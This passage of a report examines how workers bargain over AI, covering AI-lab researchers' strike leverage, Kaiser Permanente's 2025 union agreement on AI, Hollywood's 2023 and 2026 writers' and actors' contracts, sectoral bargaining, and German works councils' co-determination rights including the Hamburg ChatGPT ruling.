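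Even a recognised union might not be able to negotiate over how fast AI is developed. US employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they can usually refuse to discuss basic decisions about what to produce. In Britain, a union recognised through the statutory procedure has a right to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays. US law also exempts ordinary union activity from antitrust claims, but courts have denied the exemption when unions and employers combined to restrict what companies sell. A union that asked every developer to train models more slowly could therefore face the same antitrust claims as the companies.

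A union could more easily bargain to protect employees from being fired for refusing dangerous work or reporting a failed test. As a precedent, many American airlines have agreements with pilots' unions and the aviation regulator that let pilots report most of their own mistakes without punishment. These agreements help an airline learn about problems before a crash, though they don't set limits on how many planes it flies.

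AI researchers may not want to strike, because many receive much of their pay in shares. If a six-month delay cuts the value of those shares by 10%, an engineer who holds $5 million worth loses $500,000. Such employees have a strong reason to hope that the danger is exaggerated. But wealth also makes it easier to protest, since an engineer who has sold some shares could stay off work for years, while a warehouse packer may not be able to miss two weeks' wages.

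Replacing strikers would be hard if most researchers took part, but much easier if only the 4% who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. Companies may also come to need fewer researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

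The effect on a strike depends on what the agents can do without the strikers. Suppose that half of a company's researchers walk out.

| Share of research that AI does | Research lost if AI carries on alone | Research lost if AI needs the strikers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% |

OpenAI is probably not yet in the middle row. Its 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, and people still decide which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. For now, automation could even strengthen the researchers' position, because each of them directs more work and would leave a larger gap if they left. It would weaken quickly once agents could choose and check experiments too.

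Some signatories described this change in their own jobs. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude high-level instructions and let it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote that the models did more of the work every month. Both wanted a way to slow automated AI research before it became dangerous. If they ever have to strike to get one, they will need to do so while the research still depends on them.

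## Kaiser Permanente's agreement with its unions on AI

Unions at AI companies are mostly too weak to negotiate, but many American hospital workers have belonged to recognised unions for decades. Kaiser Permanente, a not-for-profit organisation that insures and treats patients, has 12.9 million members and more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff. In August 2025 negotiators for Kaiser and the Alliance agreed on how workers would take part in Kaiser's decisions about AI.

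The AI agreement grew out of a partnership that Kaiser and its unions set up in 1997. Kaiser had faced strong competition and a series of strikes in the mid-1990s, and the head of the federal mediation service brought Kaiser's chief executive and the union leaders together. The partnership gave unions a part in business decisions that American employers normally make alone. One of its first results was an agreement that protects workers from layoffs when Kaiser restructures or introduces new technology. That protection still applies, so the people who negotiated over AI in 2025 spent little time on job losses.

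### Bargaining over interests

Kochan, Kelly and Minster attended the talks as observers and give a detailed account of them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). They saw the unions' private meetings but not management's, and both sides could comment on a draft before publication. Before he became an observer, Thomas Kochan of MIT had suggested that the two sides set up a joint group on AI and had shown them a plan for involving workers at every stage.

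In February 2025 about 300 union leaders and 80 managers held a joint conference to prepare for the negotiations, although each side normally prepares alone. In workshops on AI, some participants feared for their jobs, while others already used AI at work. Union leaders also wanted raises to make up for what their members had lost to inflation, but Kaiser's leaders warned of hard years ahead.

Seventeen union representatives and seventeen managers then met six times between May and August, for more than 150 hours in total. They used *interest-based bargaining*, in which both sides first explain why they want something and then look for a solution that suits both. In ordinary bargaining, a union might demand a veto over new software, the employer would refuse, and the two would trade concessions until they reached a compromise. The facilitators illustrated the interest-based approach with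 the example of people arguing over an orange. In the usual version of the story, one person wants the juice and the other wants the peel, so both can have everything they need.

Kaiser's managers mainly wanted to adopt new tools quickly. The union representatives answered that consulting workers early would save time, because staff would notice design faults before Kaiser had to pay to correct them. They described tools that Kaiser had bought without first consulting the people who would use them. This argument made it easier for managers to accept more worker participation without giving up speed.

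Kochan and colleagues believe that ordinary bargaining could not have produced the agreement, though they had no comparison case to test this. The method works only if people are frank about what they want, but some managers admitted only in private that they doubted the value of another joint committee. It also requires the right people to take part, but few of the managers present decided which technology Kaiser bought, and some union members wondered who did.

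### The dispute over "inception"

The unions wanted workers to take part from the *inception* of a project, when somebody first defines the problem. Managers sometimes said the earliest realistic point was the start of planning to introduce a tool. The difference can decide whether a hospital buys the tool at all. For example, if patients wait too long on an advice line, nurses who help define the problem can point out that the line has two vacancies and needs people rather than software. If they join after the purchase, they can only ask for better training.

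Several union representatives argued that existing agreements already required early involvement. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *2021 National Agreement* (2021) does describe the partnership as involving unions "in organizational decision making at every level". Managers objected that purchases involve confidential information and specialist knowledge, and that union representatives are busy. Kaiser's regions and departments also buy technology separately, so no one person may know about every trial. When the unions asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, managers replied that it might not be feasible to make one. That is a fair description of a decentralised organisation, but unions can hardly join projects early if nobody can tell them which projects exist.

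One manager objected to the word "inception" because trials start in many places, so workers and managers could disagree about when a project had begun. A promise to involve workers at inception might then lead to many *grievances*, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken a contract. But workers could file those grievances only if the promise bound Kaiser, which is why the word was worth having.

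The subgroup considered giving union representatives seats on Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers again raised concerns about confidentiality and expertise. It also rejected adding AI to the work of a joint task force on costs, whose agenda was already full. Instead it agreed to create a new task force and to leave the word "inception" out of the agreement. The approved text, *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025), promises that "employee input will be incorporated into the AI and technology lifecycle", which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. Kaiser could therefore ask for workers' input only when it introduces a tool and still argue that it had kept its promise.

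### What the agreement contains

The task force has ten members, five from labour and five from management. It discusses national projects, defined as those that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and can take up workers' concerns about the use of AI in hiring, performance reviews and discipline. It can only make recommendations, and Kaiser could reject even a unanimous one, so it is at most L1 on the Democracy Levels scale. If the task force had to approve each purchase, the equal numbers would give the unions a veto. When negotiators agreed to set it up, UFCW Local 324 (2025), one of the Alliance's unions, told its members that the Alliance was making sure they "stay at the center of every decision", but the final text gives them much less than that.

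The agreement also gives a larger role to Kaiser's roughly 3,500 *unit-based teams*, in which frontline staff, managers and often doctors from one department meet to improve how they work. The teams will learn how to spot problems that AI might solve, and Kaiser's database of team projects will record their ideas as well as approved projects. A team that proposes a tool is involved from the beginning, which partly meets the unions' original demand. But teams gain no power to stop a tool that somebody else proposes.

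There is some evidence that the teams make new technology easier to accept. The Labor Management Partnership's *Workforce of the Future* describes a survey in which 82% of employees thought it important for technology to support their unit's work, but 52% thought this was difficult. Team participants saw more value in technology and less difficulty in introducing it. The teams may have caused this, or people who like new technology may be more likely to join them.

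A preamble sets out commitments on human care, employee voice and ethical use. On care, the negotiators had argued about whether workers could "override" an AI system. Managers said that licensed clinicians already had a legal duty to make their own decisions, but the unions also represented unlicensed workers, whose experience might lead them to disagree with a system too. The compromise requires AI to complement clinical judgement and professional practice "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

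Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble establishes no clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails. It comes closest where it states that Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice" about any new AI that monitors workers' productivity or performance. A union can pursue a dispute about this under its local contract, but the clause only requires Kaiser to inform the union and doesn't give the union a right to refuse the monitoring.

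### A triage assistant under the agreement

Suppose Kaiser wants to install software that questions patients who call an advice line and ranks how urgently each one needs a nurse. The software also records how quickly nurses handle their calls.

| What happens | What workers can do | Their power |
|---|---|---|
| A unit-based team discusses long waits on the advice line | Propose software, more staff or something else | Advise |
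| Kaiser chooses software for two markets | Raise objections through the task force | Advise |
| Kaiser plans to change the nurses' duties | Ask, through their local union, to negotiate over the effects | Possibly delay |
| Kaiser starts to monitor the nurses' speed | File a grievance if Kaiser did not tell the union | Insist on notice |
| The software ranks an ill caller as low priority | Overrule the ranking, if they are licensed nurses | Refuse one recommendation |
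| Kaiser needs fewer nurses | Use the older job-security agreement | Resist layoffs |

The workers' strongest powers in this example mostly come from outside the AI agreement. Local unions could already negotiate over changes to their members' work, and the new text confirms that the task force does not replace those negotiations. Licensing law makes nurses responsible for their own decisions, and the protection against layoffs dates from the early years of the partnership. The AI agreement adds advice, notice and a chance to hear about a project sooner, but nobody in the table can refuse the software itself.

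Kaiser could also try the software in a single market first. The task force would then have no automatic right to discuss it, though it could agree to review a large project at either side's request. By the time Kaiser extended the software to a second market, it might have signed a long contract with the supplier and reorganised the advice line in the first market.

Kaiser Permanente has already automated some triage. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes a psychiatry department in Walnut Creek, California, where a team of nine triage clinicians shrank to three in just over three years while automated tools took over some of the work. Staff blamed fewer triage workers and more AI for dangerous delays and missed diagnoses. Kaiser says its physicians and care teams, not AI, make the medical decisions there. Both accounts could be accurate,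 because software that determines how long patients wait can affect their treatment even if clinicians choose that treatment.

Protection against layoffs would not necessarily keep such a team at nine, since an employer can leave posts empty when people move or retire. The AI agreement sets no minimum number of triage staff, so Kaiser could lose the people it would need if it ever wanted to cancel the software. The agreement has even less effect on frontier development. Kochan and colleagues hope that a customer as large as Kaiser could persuade developers to build tools that support workers instead of replacing them. That might change the product Kaiser buys, but it wouldn't limit how powerful a model the developer trains.

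The researchers' other main concern is the lack of a link between the task force and the teams. If each of 3,500 teams submitted two ideas a year, a task force that met for four hours every month and did nothing else would have about 25 seconds for each idea, so somebody has to sort them first. The agreement makes regional or local partnership councils responsible for assigning that work, but the negotiators had thought the councils too overloaded, and too different from one another, to do it consistently. They left the task force to work out much of the arrangement later.

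### Two strikes and a return to local bargaining

The negotiators finished the AI terms on 22 August 2025 but were still far from agreeing on pay. The old national contract expired at the end of September. In early October Kaiser offered a general pay rise of 21.5% over four years, and Alliance unions went on strike for five days that month. *We will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*, a union petition, accuses Kaiser of walking away from national bargaining on 15 December. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Know the facts about the shift to local bargaining* (2026), the company moved all the open issues to local negotiations on 21 January, though Kochan and colleagues place its withdrawal in February. In *Local bargaining tables are the most effective path to secure new contracts*, Kaiser attributed the move to a lack of progress on pay and accused the Alliance of breaking the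 partnership agreement.

UNAC/UHCP, an Alliance union in Southern California and Hawaii, began a longer strike in January. Becker's Hospital Review's *31,000 Kaiser workers begin open-ended strike* reports that it involved 31,000 nurses and other health workers. UNAC/UHCP's *Contracts & Bargaining* (2026) says they returned to work unconditionally after four weeks, though the company counts five. They then accepted the 21.5%. Holmes and Peasnall (2026) told Kaiser's employees in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that the Alliance's members had ratified 52 local contracts by 16 April.

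The AI terms survived because Kaiser promised to honour everything the negotiators had already agreed nationally. Kochan and colleagues commend both sides for this. But keeping the terms is modest evidence of Kaiser's commitment to worker participation, since they required little of Kaiser and left its managers free to choose the technology.

Kaiser can't run a hospital without nurses, so by Kulveit and colleagues' argument we would expect their unions to have won more than the mainly advisory terms they got on AI. The older protection against layoffs fits the argument better, because it is binding and followed a period of damaging strikes. In 2025 the unions had leverage but used their strikes mainly to press for better pay and staffing, whereas Hollywood's writers and actors had struck partly over AI. Workers who are hard to replace may be able to win binding rules on AI, but they still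 have to decide that those rules are worth a strike.

### Since ratification

The force of the AI terms now depends on which document contains them. Kochan and colleagues report that the parties attached them to every local contract. But OFNHP (2026), an Alliance union in Oregon, told its members that the AI terms would go into a separate Partnership Addendum, while pay and working conditions would go into local contracts, where members could enforce them through grievances. UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026) describes the same division. Local contracts last until 2029, so the AI terms would be much safer there.

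The addendum is less secure. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a memorandum for unions in Oregon and Hawaii, sets the addendum's first term to end on 31 December 2026, the same day that talks on how to "reconstitute" the partnership are due to finish. If the two sides can't agree on a new term, the addendum lasts as long as the partnership agreement does, so the AI terms could end if the partnership ended. The memorandum also leaves the unions and Kaiser to finalise which subjects belong in which document, so the duty to give notice of monitoring could still end up in local contracts.

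There is little evidence that the task force has influenced any decision. The agreement required the parties to set it up within 120 days of ratification, or by mid-August 2026 if we count from Kaiser's announcement. In July, Kochan and colleagues described its launch as still to come. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, published in late September, says the task force sets AI strategy for the whole organisation, but the contract doesn't give it that much power. The article also reports that Kaiser is upgrading the database of team projects. But neither Kaiser nor the Alliance appears to have published the task force's recommendations or an example of a tool the task force changed. Kaiser is already using the agreement in its publicity, and its *Artificial intelligence* page quotes the MIT report's description of it as a "breakthrough agreement".

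The California Nurses Association, which is outside the Alliance, has also been pressing Kaiser over AI. It began negotiating for 25,000 Kaiser nurses in July, and *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (Vinasco, 2026) reported that they planned pickets across California on 1 September. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes and that AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser denied using average call times to assess performance and said that people reviewed the results of its monitoring tools. If these nurses had the Alliance's clause on monitoring, Kaiser would have to tell their union before using a new system to score their empathy, but it could still use the system if the union objected.

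## The Hollywood strikes and industry-wide bargaining over AI

Unlike Kaiser's unions, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won rules on it that they can enforce. The writers belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors to SAG-AFTRA. Both unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains on behalf of Disney, Netflix, Amazon and most other large studios.

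### The 2023 strikes

The writers stopped work on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days. When they settled, the WGA (2023) published a comparison of what each side had wanted. The guild had asked to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts, to keep AI text from counting as source material, and to ban training AI on scripts covered by its contract. The studios rejected all three and offered an annual meeting about new technology. Most of the guild's demands concerned pay and staffing rather than AI. The guild valued its full list of demands at $429 million a year, the studios' offer at $86 million and the final deal at $233 million.

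The actors joined in July and were on strike for 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA. They wanted studios to get an actor's informed consent and pay fairly before making a *digital replica*, a computer-generated copy of the actor's voice or likeness, or using AI to change a performance. Gizmodo reported that the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, claimed studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. The AMPTP's *Statement from Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* replied that a studio could use the replica only in the film for which it had hired the actor, and would need consent for any other use. Both accounts might be true of different drafts, since the AMPTP described only its "current" proposal.

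### When a studio gives a writer an AI draft

*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints Article 72, the part of the writers' contract that covers generative AI. Under this article, AI is not a writer, so its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and other writing that studios pay for. A studio may give a writer AI text as the basis for a script, but it must disclose that AI produced the text.

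Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a screenplay for a film that will cost at least $5 million, and then hires a writer to rewrite it. The WGA contract includes a worked example of almost exactly this case, in which the studio must pay the writer for a whole screenplay, plus a supplement because the writer had no assigned material. At 2026 rates the two payments appear to be $103,822 and $23,077, or $126,899 in total, so the AI draft saves the studio nothing on the writer's minimum fee. If a person had written the draft, the studio would owe the new writer only the ordinary rewrite fee, which is at least $46,152 in WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). The studio also owes only the rewrite fee to a second writer it later hires to revise the first writer's version.

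The first writer also keeps the credit that would go to the author of a new screenplay. A film's credited writers share 1.2% of what the distributor earns from television and streaming, or $120,000 on earnings of $10 million. When writers dispute a credit, a guild committee decides and the studio must accept its ruling. This transfers power to the writers, though only over the narrow question of credit.

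Writers may use AI if the studio consents, and the result counts as their own work. A studio can't make a writer use ChatGPT to write a script, but it can require software that produces no writing, such as a plagiarism checker.

Nothing in Article 72 expressly stops a studio from filming an AI script without hiring a writer, although the guild's summary of the deal begins with the statement that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material". The studios promised only not to use AI text to evade the rules on pay and credit. They still have reason to hire writers, because US copyright law doesn't protect text that has no human author. The duty to disclose AI text also depends on the studios' honesty. If an executive retyped an AI draft and presented it as his own notes, the writer would have trouble proving otherwise.

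### Consent and pay for digital replicas

The contract SAG-AFTRA (2023) negotiated has separate rules for background actors, who have the least bargaining power. A studio that wants to scan a background actor must normally give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's signed consent. If it scans the actor on a day when they aren't otherwise working, it owes them a day's pay.

To put a background actor's replica in a second film, the studio needs a new consent that describes the intended use, and it must pay her at least the daily minimum. It can't get this consent when it first hires her, which protects actors who need the job and could hardly refuse. If the replica plays a principal role, she earns the higher rate for principal performers. Studios also promised not to use replicas to avoid hiring the background actors that the contract requires for a scene. Some studios' paperwork already included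 a general permission to use an actor's "simulated likeness", but SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) told members that such wording did not override the new rules.

A studio does not need an actor's consent for changes that leave a performance substantially as scripted, or for uses that the US Constitution protects, such as satire. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can take it to arbitration. The arbitrator can award only money, and so could not make a studio withdraw a film that copied an actor without permission.

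No arbitration ruling on the AI clauses in either union's film and television contract appears to have been published. The closest dispute concerned a video game. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces US labour law, over the use of AI to produce Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the late actor who made the voice famous, had agreed to it, but consent protects only the person being copied, not other actors who could have done the job. The union complained that the company had replaced the work of human performers without bargaining first.

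### What changed in 2026

Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the writers approved theirs on 24 April and that more than 90% of the actors who voted approved theirs in June, although only about 19% of those eligible voted. Each contract runs for four years instead of the usual three.

| Subject | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
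|---|---|---|
| AI drafts of scripts | They cannot reduce a writer's fee or credit | No change |
| Licences to train AI on scripts or performances | Writers kept their legal claims, and actors' union could discuss payment | Studios must tell the union about certain licences and discuss them on request |
| Replicas made from film footage without a scan | Actors' protection was unclear | Same protection as after a scan |
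| Replicas that the studio did not make itself | Consent required, but no minimum fee | At least the day rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Replicas that dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| AI-generated actors who resemble no real person | Studios had to notify the union and offer to bargain | They must also add significant value to the film |

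In 2023 the writers wanted to forbid training on their scripts, and they are still far from that. Under the memorandum that the WGA (2026) signed, a studio must notify the guild only if an unaffiliated company pays it for a licence to train a commercially available system that the public can use, not if the studio trains a system for its own use. Once notified, the guild can ask for a meeting about the licence, including "remuneration, if any", but it can't veto the licence or insist on payment. The guild has also kept up the fight in court. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026), in October it supported *The New York Times* in the newspaper's copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

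The actors' most contested demand concerned *synthetics*, AI-generated performers such as Tilly Norwood, who caused heated debate in Hollywood in 2025. The union was expected to propose a "Tilly Tax", which would make a studio pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider this because they had not yet used synthetics. They agreed instead not to put one in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value". They must show that the synthetic is better for the purpose than a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. The contract doesn't define significant value, so the union and the studio must negotiate over it and may go to arbitration.

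Suppose a role would pay an actor $20,000 and a synthetic costs $2,000. A Tilly Tax would raise the synthetic's cost to $22,000, so the studio would save nothing by using it. Under the actual rule, a studio that breached the contract by using the synthetic might expect an even chance of losing in arbitration. If losing meant paying $20,000 in damages, the synthetic would cost $12,000 on average, which is still less than the actor. If it meant paying $60,000, the average would be $32,000. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) confirms that damages can exceed the actor's lost pay. The rule will therefore deter studios only if arbitrators award more than lost pay, though Crabtree-Ireland expects that the month or so each case would take will also deter producers.

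Another new rule protects the unions' ability to strike. During a strike, a studio may not use an actor's replica for work that requires consent and that the actor could refuse to do. Without this rule, studios might have replaced striking actors with replicas from scans the actors had agreed to. However, the summary mentions only replicas in this rule, not synthetics. A studio might also dispute whether the rule still applied during a strike, because the contract would probably have expired by then, and US law generally requires employers to keep an expired contract's terms only until talks reach an impasse.

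Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that such contracts should become weaker as AI takes over more of the work. The Hollywood contracts became somewhat stronger when they were renewed, but studios had barely begun to replace actors, so the renewals do not test the prediction well. The next renewals, in 2030, may test it better.

### Why the studios gave way

A strike by writers stops new scripts, and a strike by actors stops filming almost at once. As the actors' strike began, the AMPTP conceded that "studios cannot operate without the performers", according to TheWrap's *Hollywood Studios Say They Presented SAG-AFTRA With ‘Groundbreaking’ AI Proposal*. Studios could release finished films and old series for a while, which helps explain why the strikes lasted so long, but their supply would eventually run out.

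It also helped the unions that one contract covered most of the large employers. In the example above, the rule on AI drafts costs a studio $80,747 per film, the difference between the two fees. A studio that accepted the rule alone and started 40 films a year from AI drafts would pay about $3.2 million a year more than a rival that refused. When all the large studios accept the rule together, none is at a disadvantage to the others. Studios don't normally need the antitrust exemption that AI developers have asked for, because US courts let employers bargain jointly with a union over pay and working conditions.

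The contract's protections bind only the producers who signed it. Other producers can use AI as they like, and if their films become popular, the studios will want the same freedom. A minimum fee also doesn't guarantee anyone a job. The WGA's summary of its 2026 deal mentions an industry contraction that had already reduced the number of jobs for writers.

### Sectoral bargaining

*Sectoral bargaining* means negotiating minimum terms for a whole industry or occupation instead of for one employer at a time. Hollywood's version is voluntary, but in some countries the government can extend an industry's contract to employers that never signed it. In France, for example, only about one worker in ten belongs to a union, but collective contracts cover nearly all employees.

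American workers usually have to organise one workplace at a time, and most have not done so. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 9.9% of employees belonged to a union in 2024, but only 5.9% of those in the private sector did. Most private employers could therefore introduce AI without having to negotiate over it.

Two Washington think tanks proposed ways to change this in late 2026. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that collective bargaining helps workers keep their jobs or find new ones when technology changes, but that high union membership is sometimes not enough without sectoral bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommends the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would penalise employers who illegally obstruct unions and send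 deadlocked first contracts to arbitration. The bill would make unions easier to form, but most would still bargain with one employer at a time.

Whether a union bargains with one company or a whole sector matters most where competition is fierce. Suppose ten call-centre companies compete for the same clients, and the only one with a union agrees to keep a person available on every line. If this raises its costs by 5%, it may lose its clients to the other nine. A sectoral contract would impose the same cost on all ten, although clients could still move their calls to another country.

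Employers object that common rules ignore differences between companies, and that a requirement a large chain can easily afford may ruin a small firm. Big companies might even welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors. In a 1965 Supreme Court case, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the largest producers of agreeing on wages that would drive small mines out of business. The court held that a union could lose its protection from antitrust law by making such an agreement. The danger to small firms seems greater with AI rules that require lawyers and months of negotiation than with a simple duty to get someone's consent.

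Employers may fight hard against industry-wide standards, as they did in California. In 2022 the state passed a law to create a council of workers, employers and officials to set standards for fast-food chains. The industry said this would raise prices and collected enough signatures to force a referendum. The two sides then compromised on a council that can raise the minimum wage but can only propose most other standards. That would probably include any rule on AI in restaurants.

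### Employers who refuse to bargain over AI

In British Columbia, many employers have refused to discuss AI at all. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that unions for dockers, health workers and teachers all met this response. At the British Columbia Institute of Technology, the staff association wanted a joint committee, the addition of AI to the contract's existing rules on technological change, and disclosure of AI monitoring with human review of any AI decision on hiring or discipline. The institute replied that AI was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on wording. The association was not convinced, but AI was not among its top priorities, and it settled without any of these terms. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their employer refused to discuss one.

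The Hollywood contracts give the employers' argument some support. The actors' 2023 rules on replicas were written mainly for scans, and within three years studios could make a replica from ordinary footage. But the two sides corrected this at the next renewal, as they do when inflation has overtaken wages. Film crews in British Columbia have a contract that defines AI, requires consultation before an employer introduces an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. Crystal Braunwarth, who represents their union, says the wording still holds up but "definitely needs a revamp". Rapid change is therefore a better argument for short contracts or regular reviews than for no rules.

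Ontario's hospital workers had even less leverage, because the law doesn't let them strike. When their talks fail, an arbitration board decides the unsettled terms. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes a ruling of 17 August that covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. Their union had asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The board refused because it thought the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. The union may be able to use that reasoning in a later dispute, since it would be harder for a hospital to argue that the article doesn't apply.

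### Frontier development

Even the strongest of these contracts do not affect whether or how fast developers build more capable AI models. Most studios are customers of AI companies and have no say over when those companies train a new model. Amazon is an exception because it owns a film studio, develops its own AI models and owns part of Anthropic. But its contracts with writers and actors cover only its film and television work.

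If unions in many industries won similar terms, developers might earn less from replacing workers and have less money for research. They could still sell to employers without unions, to consumers and to governments. A ban on training with film scripts would remove one source of data, but developers would have plenty of others. A customer's contract with its staff could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Some union leaders have asked for a pause in AI development, but a studio could not grant one.

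## German works councils and their rights over workplace AI

German employees can get some control over workplace technology without going on strike, unlike Hollywood's writers and actors, who gave up months of pay to win rules on AI. They can do this by electing a *works council*, a committee that represents everyone in a workplace in dealings with management. Its powers are a form of *co-determination*, a legal right of workers' representatives to share in certain company decisions.

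### Councils, unions and company boards

The main law, the *Works Constitution Act*, lets employees elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Everyone aged 16 or over can vote except senior executives, and agency workers can vote if their assignment is longer than three months. Regular elections take place every four years by secret ballot. A workplace with 300 employees elects nine members.

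A union represents its members, often across a whole industry, while a works council represents both union members and non-members in one workplace. Only the union can call a strike, and the council cannot make agreements on pay where unions normally negotiate it. In practice the two work closely together, and unions can put forward candidates for the council.

Employees of large German companies also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they elect half the board. Their representatives can discuss whether the company should develop AI at all, but the shareholders' side can outvote them because it can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. A works council has little influence on strategy but can delay a particular AI system.

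### When a warehouse buys scheduling software

Suppose the hypothetical warehouse, whose packers learned on Sunday evening whether they would work on Monday, is in Germany and has a works council. Its managers want software that schedules shifts and records how fast each person packs.

Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, employers must tell the works council about planned uses of AI in good time and discuss the effects while objections can still influence the plan. This resembles the involvement from "inception" that Kaiser Permanente's unions failed to get into their contract. After the discussion, however, section 90 lets employers go ahead even if the council objects.

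The council can call in an outside expert at the company's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 section 80(3) has presumed the need whenever a council must assess AI. The council and the company still have to agree on details such as who the expert is and what the work will cost.

The council's strongest power comes from section 87, which requires its consent to technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long applied this to technology that is merely able to monitor them, whatever the employer intends. According to *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from the employers' association Südwesttextil, even a theoretical ability to monitor staff is enough, so AI systems regularly need consent. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, a guide from the law firm CMS, states that software with AI components regularly triggers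 this right and gives Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a prominent example. The warehouse software also needs consent because section 87 covers how working hours are spread over the week, which would apply even if a manager had drawn up the shifts on paper.

If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a labour court appoints the neutral chair if the sides can't agree on one. The chair votes only if the others are tied. Suppose the council wants two weeks' notice of shifts and a ban on using packing speeds to discipline anyone, while the managers offer three days and no ban. The board might impose one week's notice and the ban, which would bind both sides. Either side could challenge the decision in court for exceeding the board's powers, but only within two weeks.

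The board can approve software that the council dislikes, so the council has no permanent veto. On Arnstein's ladder this arrangement is partnership, whereas section 90 provides only consultation. The company can cancel an agreement on these subjects with three months' notice, but the terms still apply until a new agreement replaces them.

*Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington, describes what happens when a company ignores each right.

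| Council's right | Can it stop an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Information and consultation on planned AI (section 90) | No, but a court can order the employer to inform and consult |
| Outside expert (section 80(3)) | No, though it may delay the project |
| Consent to technology that can monitor staff (section 87) | Yes, until the council agrees or the board decides |
| Consent to guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals, including those drafted with AI (section 95) | It can stop the employer from applying the guidelines alone |
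| Negotiation over major changes to the business (sections 111 and 112) | Usually not, but the council can force the employer to compensate staff |

A court can order a company to switch off software it introduced without the necessary consent. It may also rule that employees did not have to follow instructions based on that software.

As the last row shows, if the warehouse bought robots that replaced the packers completely, the council could negotiate over the change and obtain severance pay, but it could not make the warehouse keep the jobs. The council has more power over a system that watches the packers than over one that replaces them, although replacement is the greater threat to the packers' influence.

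### The Hamburg ChatGPT case

In January 2024 Hamburg's labour court ruled on a group works council's request for an urgent order to stop employees from using ChatGPT. A group works council represents employees across several related companies. The employer was a global manufacturer of medical technology, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). Its guidelines allowed staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, provided they opened private accounts at their own expense and used the tools through a web browser.

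Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, explain why the council lost on each of its three main arguments:

- **Conduct:** A council must consent to rules on how employees behave at work, but the court held that these guidelines only concerned how they did their jobs.
- **Monitoring:** The employer could not see what employees typed into their private accounts. It could see browser records, but the two sides already had an agreement on browsers.
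- **Health:** The council had not shown a concrete danger.

The court added that the employer still had to inform and consult the council under section 90. But breaching that section would not have justified an order to block ChatGPT, because the section does not require the council's consent.

The result would probably have been different if the company had provided the accounts, since it could then have had access to records of what each employee did. This gives employers a reason to have staff use their own accounts. An employer that pays for a secure company account may need the council's consent, while one that tells staff to use their own may not, even though it then has less control over confidential data. Many employees could be affected, since ZEW's *Employees Use AI* reports that more than half of employees in Germany use AI at work, mostly without a formal introduction by their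 employer.

The decision came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and no higher court appears to have ruled on a similar chatbot case since. But in July 2024 the Federal Labour Court took a broad view of monitoring in a case about headsets at a clothing chain. It held that the headsets required co-determination because managers could listen to staff talking to one another, even though nobody recorded the conversations. The local council still lost, because the right belonged to the central council that represented all the stores.

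### Effects on jobs and technology

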